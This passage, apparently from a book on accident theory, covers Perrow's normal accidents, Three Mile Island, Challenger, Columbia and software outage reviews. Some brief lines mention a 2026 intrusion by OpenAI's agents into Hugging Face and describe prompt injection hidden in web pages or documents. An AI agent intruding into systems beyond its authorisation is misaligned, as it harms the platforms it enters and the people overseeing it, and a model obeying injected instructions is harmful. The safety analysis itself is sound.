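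He based this on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a linear system such as an assembly line, by contrast, a fault at one station has predictable effects on the next. A system is tightly coupled when its parts depend on one another so closely that a disturbance spreads quickly, with little room for delay or improvisation. For example, the steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox reactors could boil dry in two or three minutes after losing their water supply, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in competing designs.

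Perrow sorted industries into a grid. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* includes these examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A dam that starts to fail may be impossible to stop, but everyone understands what is happening. The parts of a university interact in many surprising ways, but if a lecturer disappears, the department has time to find another. Only systems in the top right cell both produce events that people cannot understand and leave too little time to work them out.

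His argument that accidents there are unavoidable starts from the fact that parts, procedures and people will sometimes fail. Engineers can prepare for each failure separately, but not for every combination. Three Mile Island had between one and two thousand valves. A thousand valves make 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, before counting pumps, gauges and people. Most combinations are harmless, but sooner or later a dangerous one that nobody has considered will occur, and tight coupling will let the failures spread before the operators understand them.

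Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because they add parts that can interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled also pose a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for quick decisions by people at the centre who can see the whole plant, but complexity calls for people near the equipment who are free to investigate odd signals. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both. He concluded that society should abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, cut them back, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

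He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, however rare they are. The term has spread well beyond nuclear power and has been applied to the 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Was the accident preventable?

Perrow's two properties are hard to measure. Coupling can sometimes be expressed in minutes, as with the steam generators, but interactive complexity has no unit, so analysts place industries on the grid by judgement. *Accidents, Normal* first lists the air transport system, including traffic control, among complex and tightly coupled systems, then mentions that new rules for separating aircraft have loosened the coupling somewhat. Without a measure, analysts can easily decide that a system was complex because it had a baffling accident, which makes the theory very difficult to refute.

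Calling accidents "unavoidable" also leaves open how likely they are. Suppose a country runs 100 reactors for 50 years, or 5,000 reactor-years. If each reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown in a year, the chance of at least one meltdown is over 99 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, it is about 5 per cent. Perrow gives good reasons to think that the yearly chance is above zero, but the case for closing the plants depends on how large it is. In 1981 he expected about sixteen further serious accidents or near accidents in American plants within five years. No fuel has melted in an American power reactor since then, but whether he was right depends on what counts as a near accident.

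Andrew Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that management failures, especially in passing on information, explain the accident well. He adds that operators are no more to blame under this explanation than under Perrow's. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, similarly argue that people knew of the hazards behind disasters such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the idea that these disasters came from unforeseeable interactions.

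The Davis-Besse memos are the best evidence for this side. Perrow's definition requires an interaction that nobody anticipated, and Dunn had anticipated this one, including the mistake the operators would make. Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. That is convincing for the many routine reports, but much less so for a memo from the manufacturer's own engineer about something that had already happened. If the company missed the memo because it had no good way of ranking warnings, that is a management failure of the kind Hopkins describes, which a company can address.

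Perrow's strongest point is that a company could fix this particular gap and still face a different combination of failures next time. But he has few examples. *Accidents, Normal* concedes that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. If Three Mile Island was avoidable too, the theory loses its best case. The theory still helps describe what makes a plant hard to run, even for someone who rejects its pessimism.

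Dulac and colleagues take this position. They accept that complexity and coupling increase risk but think Perrow considered only one engineering solution, adding backups. Designers can also remove a hazard, use a less dangerous material or separate parts that need not affect each other. They don't have to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the harm. Ships, for example, carry lifeboats even though nobody can list every way a ship might sink. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox made a change of this kind by having the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did. Previously the reactor could keep running, which saved money but made the plant depend on the relief valve.

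### The reply of the high-reliability researchers

The social scientists who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s reached a different conclusion from Perrow. They claimed to have found organisations that run complex, tightly coupled technology for years with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues list four features that the researchers thought explained this record: leaders who prioritise both safety and performance and get everyone to agree on this, a culture that combines central and local control, constant learning from accidents and near misses, and generous backups.

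The second feature addresses Perrow's dilemma about who should be in charge. Karl Weick, one of these researchers, argued that a strong shared culture can substitute for central control. If everyone has learned the same priorities, the person nearest the problem can decide alone and still act much as senior managers would want. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew can stop a landing if they see something wrong.

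However, these organisations may not belong in Perrow's dangerous cell. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake in one place. Aircraft carriers, which the researchers observed in peacetime, could delay or divert planes in bad weather. The researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the cases support Perrow, since these systems are safe partly because they are loosely coupled and well understood.

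They also object to how the researchers chose their cases. One researcher, Karlene Roberts, counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Almost any hazardous business still in operation would pass, because an activity that is dangerous at every moment soon accumulates that many chances to fail. A better test would compare accident rates, and by that measure carrier landings are rather dangerous.

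The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on a harder case, accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. *Accidents, Normal* reports that he found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Rival groups within the system protected their own interests, so training was poor and people often failed to learn from accidents. Babcock & Wilcox had the same problem with its memos. The high-reliability research is still good evidence that some habits make dangerous work safer, but it is weak evidence that an organisation can adopt them under commercial pressure and with equipment it does not fully understand.

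### Reason's layers

James Reason used Three Mile Island as one of the case studies in his 1990 book *Human Error*, where he developed the idea of latent conditions. The accident fits his Swiss cheese model well:

| Layer of defence | Hole | When the hole appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from other plants | Babcock & Wilcox did not send out Dunn's warning | More than a year before |
| Regulation | The NRC paid little attention to small leaks | Years before |
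| Training | Operators had learned to fear a full pressurizer and had never practised this leak | Before they started work on the unit |
| Control room | The light showed the command, and no gauge showed the water in the core | When the company designed the panel and later added the light |
| Maintenance | The relief valve leaked, and someone had left the feedwater valves closed after a test | Weeks before, and about two days before |
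| Emergency cooling | Operators turned down the pumps | 4½ minutes into the accident |
| Reactor building | Small releases only, so this layer mostly held | During the accident |

Only the hole in emergency cooling was an active failure, and it made the accident much worse. The other holes, like the look-alike vials in the hospital drawer, could have been found the afternoon before the accident, so Reason's theory is more useful to a safety manager than Perrow's.

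The table simplifies what happened. An operator opened the closed feedwater valves after eight minutes, and their closure probably made little difference to the damage, except by distracting the crew. Investigators who look for holes after an accident will always find some. *Accidents, Normal* points out that nobody investigates the plants that had the same weaknesses but no accident. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell which holes mattered.

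### When layers fail together

People who see the Swiss cheese picture may also conclude that the holes line up by bad luck. Kroll and colleagues criticise the model for assuming that failures are random. This is a little unfair to Reason, who held that decisions by designers and managers make the holes, and one bad decision can make holes in several layers. But the picture does not show this, and people who use it to estimate risk can get the estimate badly wrong.

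Suppose a plant has three layers of defence, each of which fails 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000 (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). Now suppose a shared cause, such as a mistaken belief held by the whole staff, sometimes defeats all three at once. Let c be the share of occasions when this happens. If each layer still fails 1 time in 10 overall, it fails on the remaining occasions with probability q = (0.1 − c) / (1 − c). The chance that all three fail is then c + (1 − c) × q³.

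| How often the shared cause strikes | How often each layer fails | How often all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 93 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

An inspector who tested each layer separately would find 1 failure in 10 in every row, although the real danger differs by a factor of 100 between rows. If a shared cause strikes 1 time in 100, adding a fourth layer with the same weakness only reduces the chance that all the layers fail from about 1 in 93 to about 1 in 99. Keeping three layers and making the shared cause half as common reduces it to about 1 in 170.

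At Three Mile Island, the shared cause was the belief that a full pressurizer meant a full reactor. The operators' judgement, their supervisors' checks and the experts' advice were less independent than they looked, because all of them relied on the same gauge and similar training. The supervisor who came in at the end of the night had the same training, but he had not spent two hours explaining away the other readings.

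A backup is much more useful if it does not depend on whatever made the first safeguard fail. According to the NRC, American reactors of this type got an acoustic monitor on the pipe downstream of the relief valve after the accident. It detects the sound of flow, so operators can tell that the valve is open even when the control signal indicates it has closed.

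## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, appointed by President Ronald Reagan, soon learned that engineers had argued against the launch the night before because of the cold. The people responsible for the boosters had discussed the weak joints in formal reviews for years and kept agreeing that it was safe to fly, whereas before Three Mile Island the reactor's builder had failed to pass on a warning.

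### The booster joints

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built each booster in segments, and crews in Florida stacked them. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran round every joint between segments. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the primary ring into the gap to seal it. The secondary ring was a backup, and putty in front of the rings protected them from the heat.

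The designers expected ignition to squeeze the joint shut. In a 1977 test it opened instead, and later tests showed that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, pressed for a different design, but Thiokol thought the effect was minor. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. NASA reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, and waived its rule that such parts must have a backup. Several managers continued to believe that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

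### Four years of damaged rings

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight and on many later ones. The most important cases involved the field joints, which connected the segments, and the joint that attached the exhaust nozzle.

| Flight | What engineers found | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint | The review for the next flight did not discuss it |
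| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a test ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Gas had got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called this "not desirable but acceptable", partly because there was a second ring |
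| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring had lost 0.032 | Engineers blamed a leak test too weak to reveal a bad ring, and strengthened the test |

Some of the damage came from the leak test. Technicians pumped air into each finished joint, and over the years they raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch so that the putty could not hide a leak. But the air blew holes in the putty, and at ignition these holes focused hot gas on the rings. The Commission's flight-by-flight table shows a damaged field joint on one of the first nine flights, and on six of the next fifteen, after the higher pressure became standard for those joints. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure that the rings could seal.

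After the April 1985 failure, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal status for serious unsolved problems, but then waived it for six flights in a row. In July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his managers about his "honest and very real fear" of losing a shuttle. Thiokol set up a team to redesign the joint, but by October its members were complaining that they could not get help from other departments.

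In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had long been open. Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing this one, though the redesign had barely begun. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called a clerical error.

### The teleconference

The forecast for launch time on the morning of 28 January was about 26°F. The evening before, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed it by telephone for more than two hours, using charts that Thiokol had faxed to the other sites.

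The Thiokol engineers argued that a cold ring might seal too late. The primary ring had to move into place within about 0.17 seconds, before the joint opened much, and cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly. Boisjoly later compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If gas got past the primary ring after the joint had opened, the secondary ring might no longer be touching the metal.

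In a bench test, Thiokol's engineers had squeezed a rubber ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart as a joint would. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The engineers also had the rings from the January 1985 flight, the coldest so far, and the grease between those rings had turned jet black over a wide arc. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of that flight.

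This limit was easy to challenge because it was only the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and soot had also passed a primary ring on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy could point to two laboratory tests in which a ring had worked at 30°F, although not in a real joint. When NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he could not. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and asked whether he should wait until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

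Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private but took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the sketches and photographs again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. They reasoned that a ring could erode by 0.125 inches and still seal, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary did not. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

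Normally Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund told the Commission that this was reversed that night: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Four years of reviews had accepted some erosion, so launching was the default and anyone who wanted to stop needed new data. NASA's insistence on numbers usually protected the crew by stopping contractors from relying on optimism, but here it favoured the launch because nobody had done enough tests in the cold. The officials with the final say never heard of the argument, because Mulloy and his superior at Marshall considered it settled and didn't pass it on.

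### The missing comparison

The engineers had stronger evidence than they realised. The discussion covered only flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The Commission added the flights without ring damage and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

The stronger leak test complicates this, because all four cold flights came after it was introduced. A fairer comparison uses only the fifteen flights with the higher test pressure in the field joints. Six had damaged field joints, including all four cold ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six is 6/15 × 5/14 × 4/13 × 3/12, or 1 in 91. Since the pattern was noticed only after the accident, this figure alone would not prove much. But Thiokol had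 named the cold as a likely factor a year before the accident, and the Commission put the joint temperature at Challenger's launch at 31°F, far below that of any earlier flight.

### Vaughan's explanation

Many people concluded from the Commission's findings that NASA managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who was looking for an organisation that had broken rules, thought so too. She says in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that NASA appeared to be "a typical case of misconduct".

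Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts how the archives changed her mind. The waivers that had angered the Commission were a formal procedure in which managers signed a document after an extra review. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but NASA used them for every part of the shuttle. The engineers who opposed the launch had helped write the earlier assessments that accepted erosion. Vaughan also found hindsight bias in the choice of witnesses. Of the fifteen working engineers in the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

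Vaughan calls what happened the normalisation of deviance. Engineers saw damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it, judged it acceptable, and used that judgement as the starting point for the next case. She attributes this to three elements that worked together.

Through the *production of culture*, the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters came to share a belief that the joint was an acceptable risk. The belief grew out of their decisions to accept damage, each of which became a precedent when a safe flight followed.

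The *culture of production* came from outside that group. Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget and expected frequent flights. Engineers also learn early in their careers to work within limits of cost and time. Trading some safety margin for schedule therefore seemed like ordinary engineering.

*Structural secrecy* means that the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody hides anything. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis of ring damage, which mentioned the cold, was reduced to a single chart for the top-level review, and the chart left out the cold. NASA's safety staff depended on the same engineers to tell them which problems mattered.

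Vaughan shows convincingly that these people did not think they were breaking rules. Her stronger claim, that they broke none, is doubtful. Under Marshall's own definition, a constraint applied until someone fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy asked only whether the damage was within past experience. NASA also required project managers to report constraints to the shuttle programme office in Houston, whose head had never heard of this one. Vaughan treats Boisjoly's talk of "catastrophe" as routine because it was an official category that covered more than 700 parts, but that does not explain why he also wrote of his fear.

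### Columbia, 2003

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but the early ones did only minor damage, and engineers came to treat later ones as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster, and managers postponed the deadline for a remedy until after Columbia's flight. The Board also found the same budget cuts and schedule pressure as before Challenger, and found that reviews had again merely confirmed earlier judgements.

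The parallel is less exact than the Board suggests. The Board found no series of worried memos about foam like those about the O-rings. It also states that NASA downgraded the joint's official risk category before Challenger, whereas the Commission records an upgrade. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes the comparison, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so it is not independent support for her theory. Better evidence comes from her 1996 book on Challenger, in which she warned that the same pressures were returning to NASA.

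### Incubation and drift

The Board called both accidents "failures of foresight", a phrase used by the British sociologist Barry Turner. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), based on 84 official accident reports, Turner argued that disasters follow an incubation period of months or years, during which people overlook or misread a growing number of events that contradict their beliefs about a hazard. The period ends when something happens that they cannot explain away. For Challenger, it began no later than the 1977 test and ended with the accident in 1986.

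Turner explains why people fail to see a danger, and in 1997 Jens Rasmussen explained why they move towards it. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries: the points at which the organisation runs out of money, the workload becomes unbearable, or an accident happens. Managers push work away from the financial boundary, and staff try to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that boundary is until someone crosses it.

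One booster manager's account to Vaughan fits this well. He said that at the joints "we were just eroding O-rings," and he spent far more time on the parachutes because a booster sank if its parachute failed, which was expensive.

Rasmussen also devised the AcciMap, a diagram of an accident with one row for each level of the system, from government down to physical events. Investigators write the important decisions and conditions in each row and draw arrows to whatever they influenced. In words, a short AcciMap of Challenger might look like this:

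| Level | Decision or condition | Arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Congress and the White House cut the budget and expect frequent flights | Headquarters' choice of contractor, and pressure on Marshall's schedule |
| NASA headquarters | Officials choose Thiokol mainly on cost, though its design ranked last of four | The weak joint |
| Marshall and Thiokol managers | They accept the damage flight by flight and give the redesign team little support | Few tests in the cold |
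| Engineers | They suspect the cold but cannot put a number on the danger | The managers' reversal during the teleconference |
| Physical events | Cold rubber seals too slowly as the joint opens | Hot gas escapes and the shuttle breaks up |

The rows of an AcciMap are connected, unlike the slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model, so a reader can follow one budget decision down to both the joint and the schedule. The method does not measure how strong each influence was, and another analyst might draw different arrows.

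### Responsibility

Before publishing her book, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Boisjoly objected, "You make us sound like puppets." His conduct supports his objection, since he worked under the same pressures and still argued against the launch. Others had a choice too. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Lund could probably have stopped the launch by repeating his recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, could have telephoned the programme manager, as his deputy had urged him to.

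Explaining why a decision seemed reasonable does not show that nobody could have decided otherwise. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that individuals remain accountable, but NASA could not solve its problems just by replacing them. That seems right, because a new manager would have inherited the same precedents and one-page summaries.

### Telling drift from learning

Drift is also much easier to see after an accident. Every shuttle flight had anomalies, and most of them caused no harm. An engineer who relaxes a limit because a part has proved tougher than expected may simply have learned more about the part. An investigator needs evidence from before the accident to tell this kind of learning from drift.

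Failed predictions are one such kind of evidence. By mid-1985 a ring in the nozzle joint had eroded by 0.171 inches, although Thiokol's model predicted at most 0.070. Mulloy explained that the model assumed that the ring would seal, and this one had not. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Commission, pointed out that the failure should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints. Engineers who were learning would have retested that analysis before relying on it.

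It also matters whether confidence in the joint came from understanding it or only from the fact that earlier flights had returned safely. A run of safe flights is weak evidence of safety. If every launch had a 1 in 30 chance of disaster, 24 launches would still all succeed about 44 per cent of the time, and even at 1 in 10 they would all succeed about 8 per cent of the time.

Finally, an investigator can check whether anyone had decided in advance what finding would stop the flights. NASA had grounded shuttles over faulty wiring and cracked parts, sometimes for months. But as O-ring damage got worse, NASA accepted more of it. In early 1984 the engineers could reasonably claim to be learning, since they had a calculation and a test, even if the margin between them was only about 5 per cent. That claim is much harder to defend for the period after the summer of 1985.

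### Trust in AI output

Writers on AI security have borrowed Vaughan's concept. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Simon Willison quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who thinks companies are getting used to trusting the output of AI models, letting them take consequential actions and gradually dropping human checks because nothing went wrong last time. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. A year without a successful attack is even weaker evidence of safety than 24 safe launches, because attackers keep looking for new weaknesses.

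Willison describes deviance as ignoring safety protocols, which is close to the explanation Vaughan rejected. NASA held the reviews, and the right people signed the forms. An investigator looking into missed warnings at an AI company, such as those at OpenAI before its agents intruded into Hugging Face, would therefore need to examine the checks staff carried out as well as the ones they skipped.

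## Software outages and the study of successful work

The Challenger engineers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, so they missed a pattern they could have seen by including the undamaged flights. Supporters of the resilience view think accident research has the same gap, because investigators study the rare days when work goes wrong but seldom the many days when the same work goes well. Large websites are a good place to study both because small faults are common, engineers catch many of them before they become outages, and computers log much of what the engineers type.

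### Three faults that engineers caught

In March 2017 about twenty people met in New York to compare such faults. They came from IBM, the online marketplace Etsy, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, where David Woods led a research group. Woods and his frequent co-author, the physician Richard Cook, had studied how people handle trouble in control rooms and operating theatres. The group called itself the SNAFUcatchers, after military slang for a mess. Its report on the workshop, *Winter storm STELLA*, was named after a snowstorm that kept some of them in the city an extra night. Each company brought a fault that its staff had already investigated, and the participants agreed not to reveal which case came from which company.

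In the first case, engineers were setting up a test server. The set-up failed because the company's standard version of Apache, a program that delivers web pages, did not work with a new application. Someone changed the instructions to fetch the newest version, believing that this would affect only that server. But the default setting applied the change everywhere, and an automatic process began installing the new version on several hundred servers, where it would not start. As the site slowed down, the team had to guess how many servers it could lose while looking for the cause. Some of the monitoring tools also needed Apache and had stopped working. The site stayed up because automatic updating was broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

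In the second, a service that hundreds of teams used to test programs stopped responding. It recovered when engineers restarted it, then failed again. They suspected a message queue hosted by an outside supplier, although the supplier said it was healthy. They moved to a new queue anyway, and the trouble stopped. They would normally have used the failed service to make this change, but they had prepared another way to make it.

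In the third case, servers were slow to start and even simple commands took minutes. A program that processed log messages had nearly stalled, and messages were piling up behind it. The main server also had a tool that recorded every command the engineers typed, partly to help with later reviews. The tool tried to write each command to the jammed log and delayed the command until the attempt timed out, so the engineers' efforts to diagnose the problem made it worse. They were preparing for a major outage when they thought of shutting down the log program, which solved the problem. Like the zirconium in the Fermi reactor, the recording tool caused trouble even though someone had added it for a good reason.

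### What the engineers knew about their systems

The companies reconstructed these events from machine logs, saved chat messages and interviews. At the workshop, each team presented its case while the others questioned it, and the Ohio State researchers traced what people had noticed, suspected, tried and given up on.

Nobody had a complete picture of the system they were repairing. Engineers see running software only through text and graphs on a screen, and infer the rest from a mental model, their own idea of how the parts fit together. These models differed from person to person, and because the software kept changing, parts of each were out of date. A common reaction was "I didn't know that it worked this way." Woods holds that as a system gets more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate.

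The engineers coped by quickly correcting their understanding of the system. They first looked widely for anything odd, then formed and tested theories. They relied more on basic typed commands than on elaborate monitoring displays, which mostly show problems that somebody expected. Colleagues who knew other parts of the system helped, but briefing them took time away from the repair.

It is therefore quite ordinary for an engineer not to know about a default setting. Instead of asking why one engineer did not know, it is more useful for an investigator to find out who did, and whether the people making the change had any way of discovering it.

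The SNAFUcatchers call weaknesses of this kind "dark debt", because they lie in the interactions between parts and stay invisible until something goes wrong. This view is more pessimistic than Reason's, in which people can find latent conditions in advance. It seems too pessimistic for the Apache case, because anyone who read the settings could have seen that changes went to every server, and trying each change on one server first is an obvious precaution.

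The workshop is limited as evidence because each company chose its own case and engineers prevented the worst outcome in all three, so there was no comparison with teams that failed. The report also states that all such platforms would stop within a year without constant work by engineers. This is a plausible judgement from experience, but nobody measured it.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

The best-known theory behind this kind of research comes from the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel. He uses the term Safety-I for the usual idea of safety, which he and his colleagues define as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. Safety-II is a state in which as many things as possible go right.

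If every job either succeeds or fails, Safety-I's aim of fewer failures and Safety-II's aim of more successes are the same. Hollnagel (2017) illustrated this in a keynote talk with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which is also 9,999 successes. But under Safety-I people study the single failure, whereas under Safety-II they also study how the other 9,999 jobs succeeded.

One reason to study successful work is that failures are rare. Suppose a company makes 10,000 software changes a year and on average one causes an outage. Halving the risk raises the chance of a year without an outage only from 37 to 61 per cent, so managers can learn very little from such a year. But if engineers have to improvise in one change out of twenty, there are 500 improvisations a year to learn from.

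Hollnagel's deeper reason is that success and failure come from the same source. Instructions never fit the circumstances exactly, so people adjust to missing staff, late deliveries and unclear requests. These adjustments usually work, as the red tape on the hospital vials did, but occasionally they combine to cause a failure.

Studying success can mislead people who judge it only by its outcome, as happened at NASA with the safe launches before Challenger. The Apache site stayed up partly because some of its servers were badly maintained, and no company should copy that poor maintenance. Safety-II therefore depends on finding out how each job succeeded, including how much was due to luck, which takes far more work than counting successes.

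### Describing a task with FRAM

Hollnagel distinguishes work as imagined, which is how managers, designers and procedure writers think people do a job, from work as done, which is how people actually do it. The people doing the work can also have a mistaken picture of it. In the Apache case, the engineers thought they were changing one server.

His functional resonance analysis method, or FRAM, is a way of describing work as done. The analyst divides the work into functions, which are activities by people or machines, and describes each under six headings. A simple, invented description of installing a security fix at a bank might look like this:

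| Aspect | Meaning | Installing the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The security team approves the fix |
| Output | What it produces | The bank's servers run the corrected software |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | Testers have tried the fix on a copy of the system |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | Two engineers and some spare servers |
| Control | What guides or limits it | A written plan and a rule to stop if errors increase |
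| Time | When it must happen | Between 2 and 5 on Sunday morning |

The analyst then connects the functions. Here the precondition is the output of testing, another function with its own six aspects. Next the analyst asks how each function varies in ordinary weeks. If the number of fixes rises sharply, the testers shorten each test to keep up. Engineers start late because other fixes are ahead in the queue, and one person watches four installations at once. Each adjustment is reasonable, and on most Sundays nothing goes wrong. An outage occurs when a shortened test misses a defect on a night when nobody has time to reverse the change. Hollnagel compares this combination to resonance, in which small vibrations reinforce one another.

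The description suggests remedies such as limiting the number of fixes per night or applying them to a few servers first. An investigator who looked only for a broken layer of defence might have trouble finding one, because the testers did their tests and the engineers followed the plan.

FRAM does not show how strong the connections between functions are, and the analyst must choose which to include. Each function's output can affect any of the other five aspects of every other function, so ten functions have 450 possible connections (10 × 9 × 5). Two analysts can easily produce different diagrams of the same task, as they can with AcciMaps.

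### Questions for a review

Hollnagel also describes four abilities that an organisation needs in order to cope with changing conditions. He calls them potentials, because having them does not guarantee a good result. In another keynote, Hollnagel (2017) lists questions for assessing them, for example how many resources an organisation keeps ready and how long it takes to interpret a measurement. For an outage, they might become:

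| Potential | What it means | Questions for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Knowing what to do when something happens | Did staff have a response ready? Could the people who noticed the problem start it? |
| Monitor | Knowing what to look for | What was the first sign, and how long did it take to understand it? Did the monitoring depend on the failing system? |
| Learn | Knowing what has happened before | Had staff caught a similar fault earlier? Did anyone outside their team hear about it? |
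| Anticipate | Knowing what to expect later | Which changes in workload, suppliers or equipment had made trouble more likely? |

Woods focuses on what happens when a system is stretched past its limits. *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise* (Woods, 2019) describes how people keep using an old model after it has stopped applying and discount the signs that conflict with it. Spare capacity makes this easier because it hides a growing problem.

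Suppose a site has 300 servers, needs at least 60, and loses 30 every ten minutes. After ten minutes, each remaining server has only 11 per cent more work, which looks like normal busy traffic. The work per server has doubled after 50 minutes, and after 80 minutes it is five times the normal level and the site is about to fail. A team that waits for a clear signal will have very little time left to act.

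Reviewers should therefore establish how much spare capacity there was before the triggering event, in staff as well as machines. They should also ask how people usually do the task, what was different this time, and what kept the harm from spreading. The last question matters equally for the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test of 2026.

### Blameless reviews

Many software companies investigate outages through a "blameless postmortem", a term that the engineer John Allspaw and others adapted from medicine. One or two experienced facilitators collect logs and chat messages and interview the people most involved. A few days or weeks after the outage, five to more than fifty people meet for about an hour. A facilitator presents a timeline, and participants add what they saw, did and thought at each point. If someone criticises a colleague, the facilitator turns the discussion back to the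 circumstances. The meeting usually ends with a list of repairs. One company in the New York workshop holds a separate meeting for repairs about ten days later, because the pressure to produce a list can cut the analysis short.

Such reviews aim, as in a just culture, to get honest information. But the SNAFUcatchers point out that most of them only avoid penalising people, and often only when the damage was small. Blame means attributing the outcome to a particular source, so an engineer is still blamed, even without a penalty, when the minutes list "an incorrect command by the on-call engineer" as the cause of the outage.

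Reviews become rituals when their main purpose is to show that the company has done something. After an expensive outage, senior managers or regulators take an interest, and participants may read out carefully checked statements while avoiding certain subjects. The technical staff usually notice and learn to avoid those subjects too. Companies also file the findings in what one person called a "write-only memory", a library that hardly anyone reads.

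Even sincere reviews can be narrow. Those the SNAFUcatchers examined concentrated on software and seldom considered staffing, deadlines or management. The blameless approach may contribute to this, because a facilitator who steers the conversation from people to technology protects both the engineer who typed the command and the manager who halved the time for testing. A company can check for this problem by looking at whether its reviews have ever changed a deadline or a staffing level, which is much harder than fixing a default setting.

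### The American outages of November 2026

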